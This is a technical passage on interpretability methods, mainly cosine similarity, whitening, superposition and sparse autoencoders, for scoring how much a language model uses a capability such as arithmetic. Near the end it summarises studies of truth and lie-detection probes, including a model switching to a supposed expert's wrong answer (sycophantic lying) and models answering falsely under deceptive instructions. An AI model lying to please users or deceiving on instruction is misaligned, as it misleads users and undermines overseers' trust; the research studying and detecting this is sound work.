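Cosine similarity can also behave differently for common and rare words. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared human judgments with cosines from BERT, another older model, on pairs of sentences that use the same word. For the most frequent words, people judged that the word had the same meaning in 54% of the pairs, but a cutoff on the cosine picked out only 25%. The activations of a frequent word spread over a larger region of the space, which may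 be why two uses with the same meaning end up further apart. Adding word frequency to a model that predicted human ratings from cosines barely helped, so there may be no simple correction. If numbers behave the same way, a sum with common numbers like 10 and 20 could score differently from one with 7,319 and 4,086 for reasons unrelated to calculation.

### Centring, whitening and the Mahalanobis cosine

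The usual remedy is to rescale the space so that large coordinates count for less. Let μ be the average activation over some large collection of texts, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how much each pair of coordinates varies together. There are three degrees of correction:

- Centring replaces x with x − μ.
- Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. This is what Timkey and van Schijndel recommend, and it brought the cosines closer to human judgments of word similarity.
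- Whitening replaces x with Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ). It removes the correlations between coordinates as well, so that the activations vary by the same amount in every direction.

How to whiten a reference vector depends on whether it is a difference of means or a probe. A difference of means is made from activations, so it should be whitened like an activation. A probe is a set of weights applied to activations, so it needs the opposite correction. If whitening shrinks a coordinate of the activations by a factor of ten, the probe's weight on that coordinate has to grow by a factor of ten to give the same reading. In the table, u and v are centred activations or differences of means, and w and z are probes.

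| What we compare | Similarity after whitening |
|---|---|
| An activation with a difference of means, or with another activation | uᵀΣ⁻¹v / (√(uᵀΣ⁻¹u) √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)) |
| Two probes | wᵀΣz / (√(wᵀΣw) √(zᵀΣz)) |
| An activation with a probe | wᵀu / (√(wᵀΣw) √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u)) |

The formula for two probes is the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which is the ordinary correlation between their readings across the texts. The numerator is the covariance of the readings, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations.

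Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. One probe has weights (1, 3) and another has weights (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9) / 10, or −0.80, which makes them look nearly opposite. But the first coordinate varies so much more than the second that it accounts for nearly all the variation in both probes' outputs. The probes' Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9), or 0.83, and they would rank most texts in nearly the same order.

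For an activation and a difference of means, the correction is the opposite of the one for probes. Suppose the difference of means points along (0, 1) and the centred activation is (10, 1), which is one standard deviation above average on both coordinates. The ordinary cosine is 0.10. Whitening divides the first coordinate by ten, which turns the activation into (1, 1) and raises the cosine to 0.71. Using the formula for probes by mistake would multiply that coordinate by ten and lower the cosine to 0.01.

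Whitening helps because it can make the scores almost exactly proportional to the size of the arithmetic part. Whitened activations have an average squared length equal to the number of coordinates, so in a model with 4,096 coordinates a typical length is about 64. If the background is close to that length for every text, arithmetic parts of 1, 2 and 5 standard deviations score only 0.016, 0.031 and 0.078. In practice the background's length will vary, particularly for texts unlike the ones we used to estimate Σ.

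Σ is also hard to estimate. With 4,096 coordinates, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, too many for a few hundred examples to determine. Whitening needs either a very large number of activations or a method that makes assumptions about Σ. Like the zero point after centring, the result depends on which texts are used.

### How much the weighting matters

The best evidence comes from probes for truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to tell true statements from false ones, or honest answers from lies, in several domains. They then tested each probe on the other domains. They measured success by AUROC, which for true and false statements is the chance that the probe scores a random true one higher than a random false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

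If cosine similarity between probes is informative, probes with similar directions should do well on each other's data. The ordinary cosine predicted this only moderately, with a linear fit explaining 56% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.56). The Mahalanobis cosine, with Σ taken from the test data, had an R² of 0.98.

The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs where a probe trained on one domain worked almost perfectly on the other. A probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the uneven spread of the data. The activations have 8,192 coordinates, but nearly all of the variation lies along fewer than 200 directions. A probe's weights in the thousands of other directions barely affect its output, yet they count fully in the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the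 ordinary cosine's R² ranged from 0.55 down to 0.01, while the Mahalanobis cosine's never fell below 0.95.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) repeated the test on three models, several layers and 24 datasets, which also covered gender classification and general language tasks. The R² of the Mahalanobis cosine was at least 0.935 in all eight conditions. The R² of the ordinary cosine ranged from 0.06 to 0.72, and was 0.44 in the condition closest to the original experiment.

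They also worked out why the relationship is so nearly a straight line. Let s be the gap between a probe's average readings for the two classes, divided by the typical standard deviation within a class. If the readings in each class follow a bell curve, then AUROC = Φ(s / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let m be the largest value of s that any probe could reach on the test data. The Mahalanobis cosine between the probe and the one that reaches m is

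(s / m) × √((1 + m²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

When m is large, this is very close to s / √(s² + 4), which is the response curve from the start of this section with a background of 2.

| s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Both columns flatten at nearly the same rate as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line. But neither is linear in s. Doubling the separation between the classes from 2 to 4 raises the Mahalanobis cosine only from 0.71 to 0.89. A high R² here means that the cosine tracks another bounded score, so it doesn't show that equal increases in the cosine correspond to equal increases in separation.

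The derivation assumes that the two classes are the same size, that the readings follow bell curves, that m is large and that the reference is the best possible linear probe for the test data. In the language model data m was always above 20, and logistic probes were close enough to the best one. Simulations suggest that the bell curves matter least. The other assumptions matter more:

| Change | R² of the Mahalanobis cosine |
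|---|---|
| Using a difference of means as the reference | 0.79 |
| Using only the variation within each class for Σ | 0.83 |
| Very unequal classes (simulated) | 0.84 |
| Small m (simulated) | 0.67 |
| Ignoring correlations between coordinates | 0.44 |

The last row shows that standardising coordinates may not be enough. On the general language tasks, ignoring the correlations reduced the R² from 0.936 to 0.002.

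These results are encouraging for measuring arithmetic, but indirect. They show how well two probes agree across a whole dataset, and the reference probe requires labelled examples from the test domain. The Mahalanobis cosine is a correlation between the probes' readings, so it makes sense that a probe that agrees with a very accurate one is also accurate. Neither paper tests whether the similarity between a single activation and a reference rises as the model uses more of a capability. The papers do show that the ordinary cosine can be badly misleading about which directions matter, and that the activations contain the data needed to correct it.

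### Can the same behaviour come with different cosines?

A deeper objection is that a model's behaviour may not determine the cosine similarities between its activations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues start from the principle that a similarity measure should be unaffected by any change that preserves the model's output probabilities. Cosine similarity fails this test in several settings, though it isn't obvious that the hidden activations of a language model are one of them.

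Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommender systems that represent each user and each item, such as a film, as a vector. The dot product of the two vectors predicts how much the user will like the item. Suppose a user is (2, 3) and two films are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions are 5 and −1, and the cosine between the films is 0. Now multiply every user's second coordinate by ten and divide every film's by ten. The user becomes (2, 30) and the films become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The predictions are still 5 and −1, but the cosine between the films is now 0.98.

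Whether training allows this rescaling depends on regularisation, the penalty that keeps a model's numbers small. Steck and colleagues analysed two common penalties. One applies to the product of the user and item matrices, which rescaling doesn't change, so any rescaled version is an equally good solution. In an extreme case, one valid solution gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. The other penalty applies to the two matrices separately. Solutions can then differ only by rotation, which doesn't affect cosines, so the cosines are unique, though not necessarily good measures of similarity. The proofs cover only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but they don't show this.

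Bouhsine replied that the problem is training with dot products and then comparing with cosines. Bouhsine argues that keeping every item vector at length one during training removes the freedom to rescale coordinates, and that normalising after training is too late because arbitrary stretching has already changed the angles. This is right in most cases, but the proof misses an exception. The films (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) both have length one and a cosine of 0. Stretching the first coordinate and shrinking the second can turn them into (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which also have length one but have a cosine of 0.5. A large and varied set of items would rule this out, since no such stretch could preserve all their lengths.

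Nielsen and Grivas (2026), in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, prove a result that does apply to language models, but only at the very end of the network. A language model has an output vector for each token in its vocabulary, called an unembedding. It takes the dot product of its final activation with every unembedding and converts the results to probabilities with the softmax function:

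P(token y) = exp(f · g(y)) / Σ exp(f · g(y′))

Here f is the final activation, g(y) is the unembedding of token y, and the sum runs over all tokens. Adding the same vector v to every unembedding multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(f · v), which cancels. This leaves the probabilities unchanged for every input but can change the angles between the unembeddings. *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026) gives an example with two unembeddings, (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), whose cosine is 0.8. Adding (−0.75, −0.75) to both gives (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), with a cosine of −1. Adding (−1.25, −0.25) instead gives a cosine of 1. The paper proves that this is possible for any two different unembeddings.

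Centring the unembeddings removes this ambiguity, but the cosines still aren't informative about probabilities. Nielsen gives a centred example in which two labels with a cosine of 0.8 can never tie for most likely, while two labels with a cosine of about −0.6 can. Nielsen and Grivas show that the cosines between differences of unembeddings do determine which rankings of the labels a model can produce.

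None of this applies directly to a similarity score for arithmetic, which compares activations rather than unembeddings. Nielsen points out that adding a vector to every activation generally does change the probabilities, so the proof doesn't carry over. Theory about activations also mostly covers only the final layer. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), for example, considers only the last representations before the softmax because existing results cover those.

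Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, extends the argument to hidden layers whose next step is a linear map. If that step multiplies the activation by a matrix W, we can multiply every activation by any invertible matrix D and replace W with WD⁻¹. This leaves the output unchanged but can change the cosines. Cain tested this on two small image classifiers. On handwritten digits, the predictions were identical, but the cosines between activations changed by 0.13 on average, and an image kept about eight of its ten nearest neighbours. On colour photographs, the cosines changed by 0.05.

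The residual stream of a transformer doesn't meet Cain's condition, because a normalisation step comes before the linear map. Stretching one coordinate changes the vector's length, so RMSNorm divides by a different number and the compensation fails. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT* that we can rotate the whole residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer without changing its output, if we first move the gains into the neighbouring weights and then adjust the weights to match the rotation. Sweeney (2026) shows in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that if the gains stay where they are and differ enough between coordinates, the weights can compensate only for rotations and reflections that reorder the coordinates or flip their signs. These rotations and reflections all preserve the angle between an activation and its reference,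 so they don't make the cosine arbitrary.

This protection depends on where we record the activations. Moving the gains into the next weights doesn't change the residual stream. But activations recorded just after the normalisation step, gains included, will differ before and after the move, even though the model computes the same thing. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this move as a routine part of rewriting a model. For these recordings, the gains have the same effect as the arbitrary rescaling in recommender systems.

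Cosine similarity can also mislead in models that use LayerNorm, such as GPT-2. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, so adding 10 to every coordinate doesn't affect what the model computes, but it can change the cosine a lot. The vectors (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1) have a cosine of −0.5, which rises to 0.99 after adding 10 to each coordinate. Subtracting the average of each activation's coordinates before computing the cosine fixes this.

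Even where the cosine is arbitrary, it is stable within a single model with fixed weights. The same text always gives the same activation, and a researcher can check how the score relates to behaviour in that model. But two models could give identical answers to every word problem and still have different arithmetic scores on all of them, so a higher score in one model isn't by itself evidence that it used more arithmetic than the other.

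## Interference from other features sharing the same space

So far we have assumed that the background is at right angles to the reference, so it can lengthen an activation but can't change its projection. This can't be true of every feature if a model has more features than dimensions. A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably represents far more properties of text than that. Some directions must then overlap, so the projection onto one includes a little of the others. Researchers call this arrangement superposition, and they call the unwanted contributions interference or cross-talk.

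### Why features share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data to see when features share space. Each input is a list x of feature values. Each value is zero with some fixed probability, the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into fewer numbers, h, and then rebuild it:

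h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction the network gives to one feature, b is a learned offset, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt list, with larger penalties for more important features.

With five features and two dimensions, the network kept more features as sparsity increased. When the features were always active, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

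Features that are rarely active interfere less often. Suppose two on-or-off features share one dimension, with one at +1 and the other at −1. If only one is active, the sign of h shows which, and ReLU recovers it exactly. If both are active, they cancel and the network outputs zero for both. When each feature is independently active with probability p, this happens on p² of inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this with giving the whole dimension to one feature and treating the other as always absent. The expected squared error is 2p² with sharing and p without, or 0.005 against 0.05 for features that are active 5% of the time.

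However, a similarity score has no ReLU, so in this example the projection onto one feature's direction is −1 whenever only the other feature is active. Shi and colleagues show that no linear readout of h can explain more than half of the variation in either feature, however sparse they are. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of size 1 gives each neighbour a projection of about 0.31. The network can remove these small false readings with a negative offset and ReLU, but the projection still includes them.

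Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear what generalises from their networks to real ones. The pentagon arrangements may well not generalise, but overlap between features is much harder to avoid.

### The noise from random overlap

Let f be the strength of the arithmetic feature, w its direction, and fⱼ and wⱼ the strengths and directions of the other active features. The projection onto a reference r is then

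r · h = (r · w) f + Σ (r · wⱼ) fⱼ + r · ξ

where ξ is whatever the features leave out. The sum in the middle is the cross-talk.

To estimate its size, suppose that the other directions are random and have length one. If we rotate the coordinates so that r is the first axis, the dot product of r with any other direction is just that direction's first coordinate. The squares of its 4,096 coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/4,096. A typical dot product is therefore 1/64, or about 0.016, and is as likely to be negative as positive. If 100 other features are active, each with size 1, their variances add:

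standard deviation of the cross-talk = √(100 / 4,096) ≈ 0.16

If r points exactly along w, arithmetic at strength 1 gives a projection of about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.16. This projection is more than six standard deviations above zero, so the score can easily detect strong use. At strength 0.1, the noise is larger than the signal, and a text with that much arithmetic would outscore a text with none only about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The noise is the same size at higher strengths, so telling 1.0 from 0.9 is just as hard.

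Switching to cosine similarity doesn't help. A hundred features of size 1 make a background of length 10, so arithmetic at full strength gives a cosine of about 0.10, with noise of about 0.016.

Averaging over 100 texts with unrelated backgrounds reduces the noise in the mean projection from 0.16 to 0.016, which makes a difference of 0.1 clear. So a score that is too noisy to measure how much arithmetic a model used in one answer may still show that the model uses more of it on invoices than on recipes.

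These are typical errors, and some combinations of features are much worse. If all 100 overlaps were positive, they would add up to about 1.6, more than the signal. Shi and colleagues report that guaranteeing a small error for every combination with a single linear readout requires a width that grows nearly as the square of the number of active features.

### Related features add up

Assuming that features overlap at random is optimistic, because co-occurring features often point in similar directions. In the networks Elhage and colleagues trained, correlated features were at right angles when there was room. With less room, they pointed in more similar directions, and with less still, two features a and b merged into the single direction (a + b)/√2.

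Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, repeated the exercise with correlations from real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of a set of Wikipedia articles, then trained a network of the same kind to compress and rebuild these lists. When the network had little space, or when training penalised large weights, words with related meanings formed clusters. The overlap within a cluster helped the network reconstruct words. For example, "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas". The network could barely recover "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but the other words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the test chunks containing "Beatles".

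This helps a network predict which words are present, since "December" is evidence of "Christmas", but it biases a measurement. Suppose ten features that often accompany arithmetic, such as digits, prices and units of time, each have a cosine of 0.2 with the reference and are active with size 1. Together they add 2 to the projection, while full-strength calculation adds 1. Ten random features would typically add or subtract only 0.05. A history of long division that activates all ten would therefore score twice as high as a bare sum that activates none, even though the history involves no calculation. Averaging over more histories of long division wouldn't fix this, because the same features would be active every time.

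The network in Prieto and colleagues can use ReLU to suppress a false signal for "Beatles" when the words that usually accompany it appear without it. A projection is linear, so it can't do this. In one of their networks, a linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, but another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout. If capabilities behave like words, a projection will be least reliable for rare capabilities.

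We can partly correct for interference by choosing a reference direction perpendicular to the features known to cause it. Suppose arithmetic points along (1, 0) and digits along (0.6, 0.8). A phone number with one unit of digits and no arithmetic still has a projection of 0.6 on the arithmetic direction. If we use (0.8, −0.6) as the reference instead, digits have a projection of 0 and each unit of arithmetic has a projection of 0.8, so dividing by 0.8 gives the correct amount of arithmetic. The logistic probe in the earlier example removed digit counts this way.

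The division also magnifies noise from everything else, by a quarter in this example. If the cosine between arithmetic and digits were 0.95, the noise would roughly triple. We can only cancel features we know about, and there must be fewer of them than there are dimensions.

### Polysemantic neurons and polysemantic directions

Interpretability researchers often worry about polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. A neuron is one coordinate of an activation. If digits point along (0.71, 0.71) and French along (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features, so neither is easy to interpret alone. But the two directions are at right angles, so neither feature affects the projection onto the other's direction. Shi and colleagues use a rotation like this to show that a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. They also describe work in which polysemantic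 neurons arose by accident during training, even though the network had enough dimensions to give each feature its own.

When the reference is a whole vector, interference depends on whether unrelated features have a nonzero projection on its direction, which would make that direction polysemantic. Two programming constructs could share many neurons and still not interfere if their directions are orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues point out that individual coordinates have no special status in the residual stream, so there is little reason to expect them to be interpretable. Individual coordinates matter more inside layers that apply a function such as ReLU to each one separately, because this encourages features to line up with neurons.

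Poorly chosen negatives can also make a reference vector polysemantic, even if the model itself has a separate direction for each feature.

### When a capability has several parts

Even without interference, a single number can't describe a capability made up of several features. Suppose a model solves a word problem using feature a to set it up and feature b to calculate, where a and b are orthogonal unit vectors. A natural reference vector for this capability is their normalised sum, (a + b)/√2.

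| Activation | Projection | Cosine with no background | Cosine with a background of length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a (only setting up) | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.139 |
| 2b (only calculating) | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.139 |
| a + b (some of each) | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.140 |

The projections are identical. Without a background, the cosine differs between an even mixture and a single part, but it is the same whichever part is present. Adding a realistic background nearly eliminates that difference.

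The reference also determines how much each part counts toward the score. If the positive examples contain three times as much setting up as calculating, the reference points along (3, 1), and a unit of setting up raises the score three times as much as a unit of calculating. Word problems with a different mix would give different weights. If we know the parts and can build a vector for each, it is better to report their scores separately.

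Mathematics is a good place to test whether the vector for a complex ability contains the vectors for its components, because mathematical definitions specify exactly how concepts are related. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, built vectors for 201 mathematical concepts using nearly the same procedure as the one described at the start. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept. The concept's vector was the average activation on its texts minus the average over all concepts, and a text's score for the concept was the projection of its activation onto that vector.

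The vectors did not combine the way definitions do. For 14 structures defined in terms of simpler ones, the best combination of the simpler structures' vectors explained about 20% of the defined structure's vector, compared with 12% to 17% for combinations of randomly chosen concepts' vectors.

The scores also didn't show which concepts include which. Every abelian group is a group, but most groups aren't abelian, so texts about abelian groups should score higher on "group" than texts about groups do on "abelian group". Across 520 such pairs and four models, this held only 54% to 59% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. A text's score on another concept did fall steadily as that concept got further from the text's own concept in the network of definitions.

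Simple word statistics from the texts showed the same pattern, and once Gangloff removed the part of the vectors' scores that these statistics predicted, the scores no longer fell with distance. Word statistics also identified texts about a given concept better than the concept vectors did, with an AUROC of 0.98 versus 0.72 to 0.79. Building a similar score for arithmetic from word counts would be an easy way to check whether the activation score reflects anything beyond vocabulary.

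Another reason for caution is that steering with a concept's vector produced texts that scored 0.21 standard deviations higher, but a second model acting as a judge detected no more of the concept in them. Inserting one sentence about the concept into a text raised its score by less, 0.15 standard deviations, and the judge detected the difference.

The models do represent inclusion. A linear probe on the 32-billion-parameter model separated true statements that an object belongs to a structure from near-miss false ones with an AUROC of about 0.98. Gangloff then built a new difference-of-means vector from questions such as whether an object is an abelian group. This vector was the average activation at the object's name for objects that belong, minus the average for objects that don't. On such questions it had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89, against 0.44 to 0.52 for the ordinary concept vector.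 The ordinary vector had missed the information because of the texts, token position and negatives used to build it. None of these tests measured how much a model used a concept, but a vector that doesn't distinguish a part from the whole is a poor basis for measuring a composite ability.

### Decomposing activations with sparse autoencoders

If superposition mixes features together, perhaps we can separate them before measuring. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to do this. It turns an activation a into a much longer list f, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

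f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is called a latent and has its own direction, a column of W_dec. These directions make up the dictionary. Training penalises inaccurate reconstruction and having too many active latents, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each activation from a few directions. Common dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model with 2,304-dimensional activations, have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

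A latent's strength is the amount of its direction that goes into the reconstruction. If the direction has length one, the strength is in the same units as a projection. Unlike a projection, it also depends on the other latents, so ideally a phone number activates the digits latent and leaves the arithmetic latent at zero.

But the training penalty can distort these amounts. A common version penalises the total strength of the latents. Suppose the penalty is 0.4 per unit of strength and only one latent is needed. If the true amount is t, the best strength f minimises (t − f)² + 0.4f, which gives f = t − 0.2, or zero if t is below 0.2. Amounts of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 then become 0.8, 0.3 and 0. The weakest use disappears from the measurement, and the ratio between the other two rises from 2 to about 2.7. Autoencoders that instead limit the number of active latents don't have this particular problem.

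### How the amount depends on the dictionary

A larger dictionary often divides a broad feature into narrower ones (feature splitting). Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with an uppercase "L". Similarly, "arithmetic" might become "addition" and "multiplication", with no latent for arithmetic in general. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that if several latents together represent one ideal feature, each shows only a scaled-down version of it.

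Absorption is harder to notice. One latent in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B seemed to detect words starting with S, but it stayed at zero on "short", where a latent for that specific word was active instead. The "short" latent's cosine with a "starts with S" probe was only about a fifth of the main latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues turned off the "short" latent, the model became much worse at naming the first letter. Removing only the latent's component along the probe direction accounted for this effect.

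This happens because "starts with S" is present whenever "short" is, so one latent that carries both incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features at right angles. The autoencoder recovered all four when they were independent, but absorption occurred once one feature appeared only alongside another. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Better training may not help, since *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) traces splitting and absorption to the best solutions of the training objective.

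All multiplication is arithmetic, so arithmetic has the kind of hierarchy that causes absorption. The table shows some possible readings for a text with one unit of multiplication.

| What the dictionary contains | Active latents | Reading for "arithmetic" |
|---|---|---|
| One latent for all arithmetic | Arithmetic at 1 | 1 |
| Two near-duplicates that share the work | Both at 0.5 | 0.5 on either |
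| "Addition" and "multiplication" | Multiplication at 1 | No such latent |
| "Arithmetic" and an absorbing "multiplication" | Multiplication only | 0 |

Every row uses the same model and text. No dictionary size guarantees correct readings, either. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that smaller dictionaries miss information that larger ones capture, while latents in larger dictionaries often break down into combinations of simpler latents. Leask suggests choosing the size that suits the task. That is sensible for exploration, but for measurement it means the experimenter chooses the unit.

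Sparse autoencoders can also merge the parts of a composite capability. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the sparsity penalty favours a single latent for two factors that often occur together. Setting up the problem and calculating the answer occur together in nearly every word problem, so the autoencoder might give them one latent and restore the ambiguity it was meant to remove.

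### Do the latents match known concepts?

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this on sentences they generated with four known properties: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most latents responded to only one property, but each property was spread over many latents. It generally took about ten latents to predict a property as well as possible, so reading only one would miss much of it. Ordinary linear probes did substantially better than the best single latents, except when two properties were almost perfectly correlated in the training data.

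Mueller and colleagues then steered the models with the latent that best matched each property. They measured selectivity by dividing the change in the intended property by the sum of the changes in all values of the other properties. Average selectivity in Gemma-2-2B ranged from 0.25 to 0.67, depending on the autoencoder type and training data. At 0.25, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one, although they are spread over seven to nine other values. The researchers set latents to five times their normal maximum, so ordinary activity may have fewer side effects. Still, a latent that detects only one property can evidently influence several.

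Steering with two latents at once changed the properties by almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering with each one alone. This suggests researchers could measure how much each latent affects each property and correct for the side effects, at least for the few properties they know about.

Good reconstruction isn't evidence that the latents are right either. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports that none of 200 attempts to recover a known artificial dictionary recovered all of it, despite near-perfect reconstruction. Shi and colleagues describe a test with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variation in the data but closely matched only three of the directions, while another type matched 99.9% of them. Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so it is hard to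 tell how many of them an autoencoder has found.

A sparse autoencoder may be more useful for explaining a similarity score than for replacing it. Each latent contributes its activation times the dot product of its direction with the reference, and these contributions sum to the reconstruction's projection onto the reference, apart from a constant. For "short", the main latent would contribute nothing and the "short" latent would contribute the missing amount. Two dictionaries that reconstruct an activation equally well along the reference give the same total, even if they divide it differently among their latents. If most of a word problem's arithmetic score comes from latents for prices and digits, the reference needs better negative examples.

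## How context, position and layer change the score

A researcher builds a reference vector from particular texts, at one layer and usually one token position, then compares it with activations from other texts. The new text might be a contract containing a sum, a word problem in French, or a message late in a long role-play conversation. Transformers mix information from earlier tokens into the current token's activation, so the same sum can produce a different activation in each setting.

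### Shifted baselines and changed directions

Only some of these differences are easy to correct. In this made-up example, the reference is (1, 0), and each row shows a text's activation without arithmetic and with it. The amount of arithmetic added is the same in every row.

| Setting | Without arithmetic | With arithmetic | Projections | After subtracting the setting's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
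| Worksheet | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Contract | (3, 5) | (4, 5) | 3 and 4 | 0 and 1 |
| Role-play | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.98) | 0 and 0.2 | 0 and 0.2 |

The contract shifts every activation by (3, 5), so a contract with no arithmetic scores higher than a worksheet full of it. Subtracting the average activation of contracts without arithmetic removes this shift completely. In the role-play, arithmetic is as strong as before but now points mostly away from the reference, so no subtraction can correct the score.

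The component that all texts share, discussed earlier, is a baseline that can be corrected for, and *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) removes it by centring. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), removing the direction that separates the spontaneous and instructed settings raised the cosine between their deception vectors, so part of the apparent difference came from the settings. Probes trained on spontaneous deception were nearly perfect on instructed deception, but probes trained to distinguish types of instructed deception did no better than chance on spontaneous deception.

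AUROC is the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one. It helps tell the two problems apart because adding the same amount to every score in a setting doesn't change the AUROC within that setting. If a vector's AUROC there drops toward 0.5, either its direction no longer fits or the noise along it has grown. If it drops well below 0.5, positive examples tend to score lower than negative ones, which noise doesn't explain well.

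### Truth probes in new settings

The truth probes of Ying and colleagues show all of these outcomes. The researchers used five kinds of truth:

- definitional (a triangle has three sides)
- empirical (water boils at 100 °C at sea level)
- logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C)
- fictional (Frodo carried the Ring)
- ethical (whether an action was wrong)

They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked Llama-3.3-70B multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. A switch to the expert's answer counted as a lie. Each lie had a control in which the same expert favoured the model's original answer to the same question. For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user would then expect false statements, so a true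 statement counted as the lie.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one dataset | New examples from the same dataset | Above 0.95 |
| One of the five kinds of truth | The other four | High, such as 0.99 from definitional to empirical |
| One of the five kinds of truth | Either kind of lying | About 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
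| All the datasets together | Each dataset | About as high as the best individual probes |

We can convert these numbers into distances with the bell-curve formula given earlier, AUROC = Φ(s / √2). An AUROC of 0.99 means that true and false statements are about 3.3 standard deviations apart on the probe's scale. At 0.55 the gap is 0.2, and at 0.28 it is −0.8. So when a statement goes from false to true, the score from a fixed reference vector would rise a lot in one setting, barely change in another, and fall in a third. If an arithmetic vector behaved like this, we couldn't interpret a score of 0.4 without knowing the setting.

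The training data partly explains the probe's AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary facts. In the expectation-inverted data, the "honest" statements are the false ones, so a probe that learned only literal truth from them would rate false statements as more honest than true ones and score near 0 on ordinary facts. A probe that learned only whether a statement meets the user's expectations might score near 1. The actual probe seems to have learned some of both. Reversing its sign would raise its AUROC on ordinary facts to 0.72, but that requires knowing in advance that the sign needs reversing in this setting.

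Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, can also change how directions relate to one another. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of the five kinds of truth and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In two Qwen models, the same pattern appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily. A reference vector validated on a base model should therefore be tested again on the chat model.

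### Instructions and conversations

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether statements were true, with an instruction to answer truthfully, an instruction to answer deceptively, or neither. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B gave the right answer 97% of the time under the truthful instruction and 10% of the time under the deceptive one. Probes on the activation just before the answer could predict the model's answer in all three conditions. But they trained a separate probe for each condition, so this doesn't show that a single direction works for all three.

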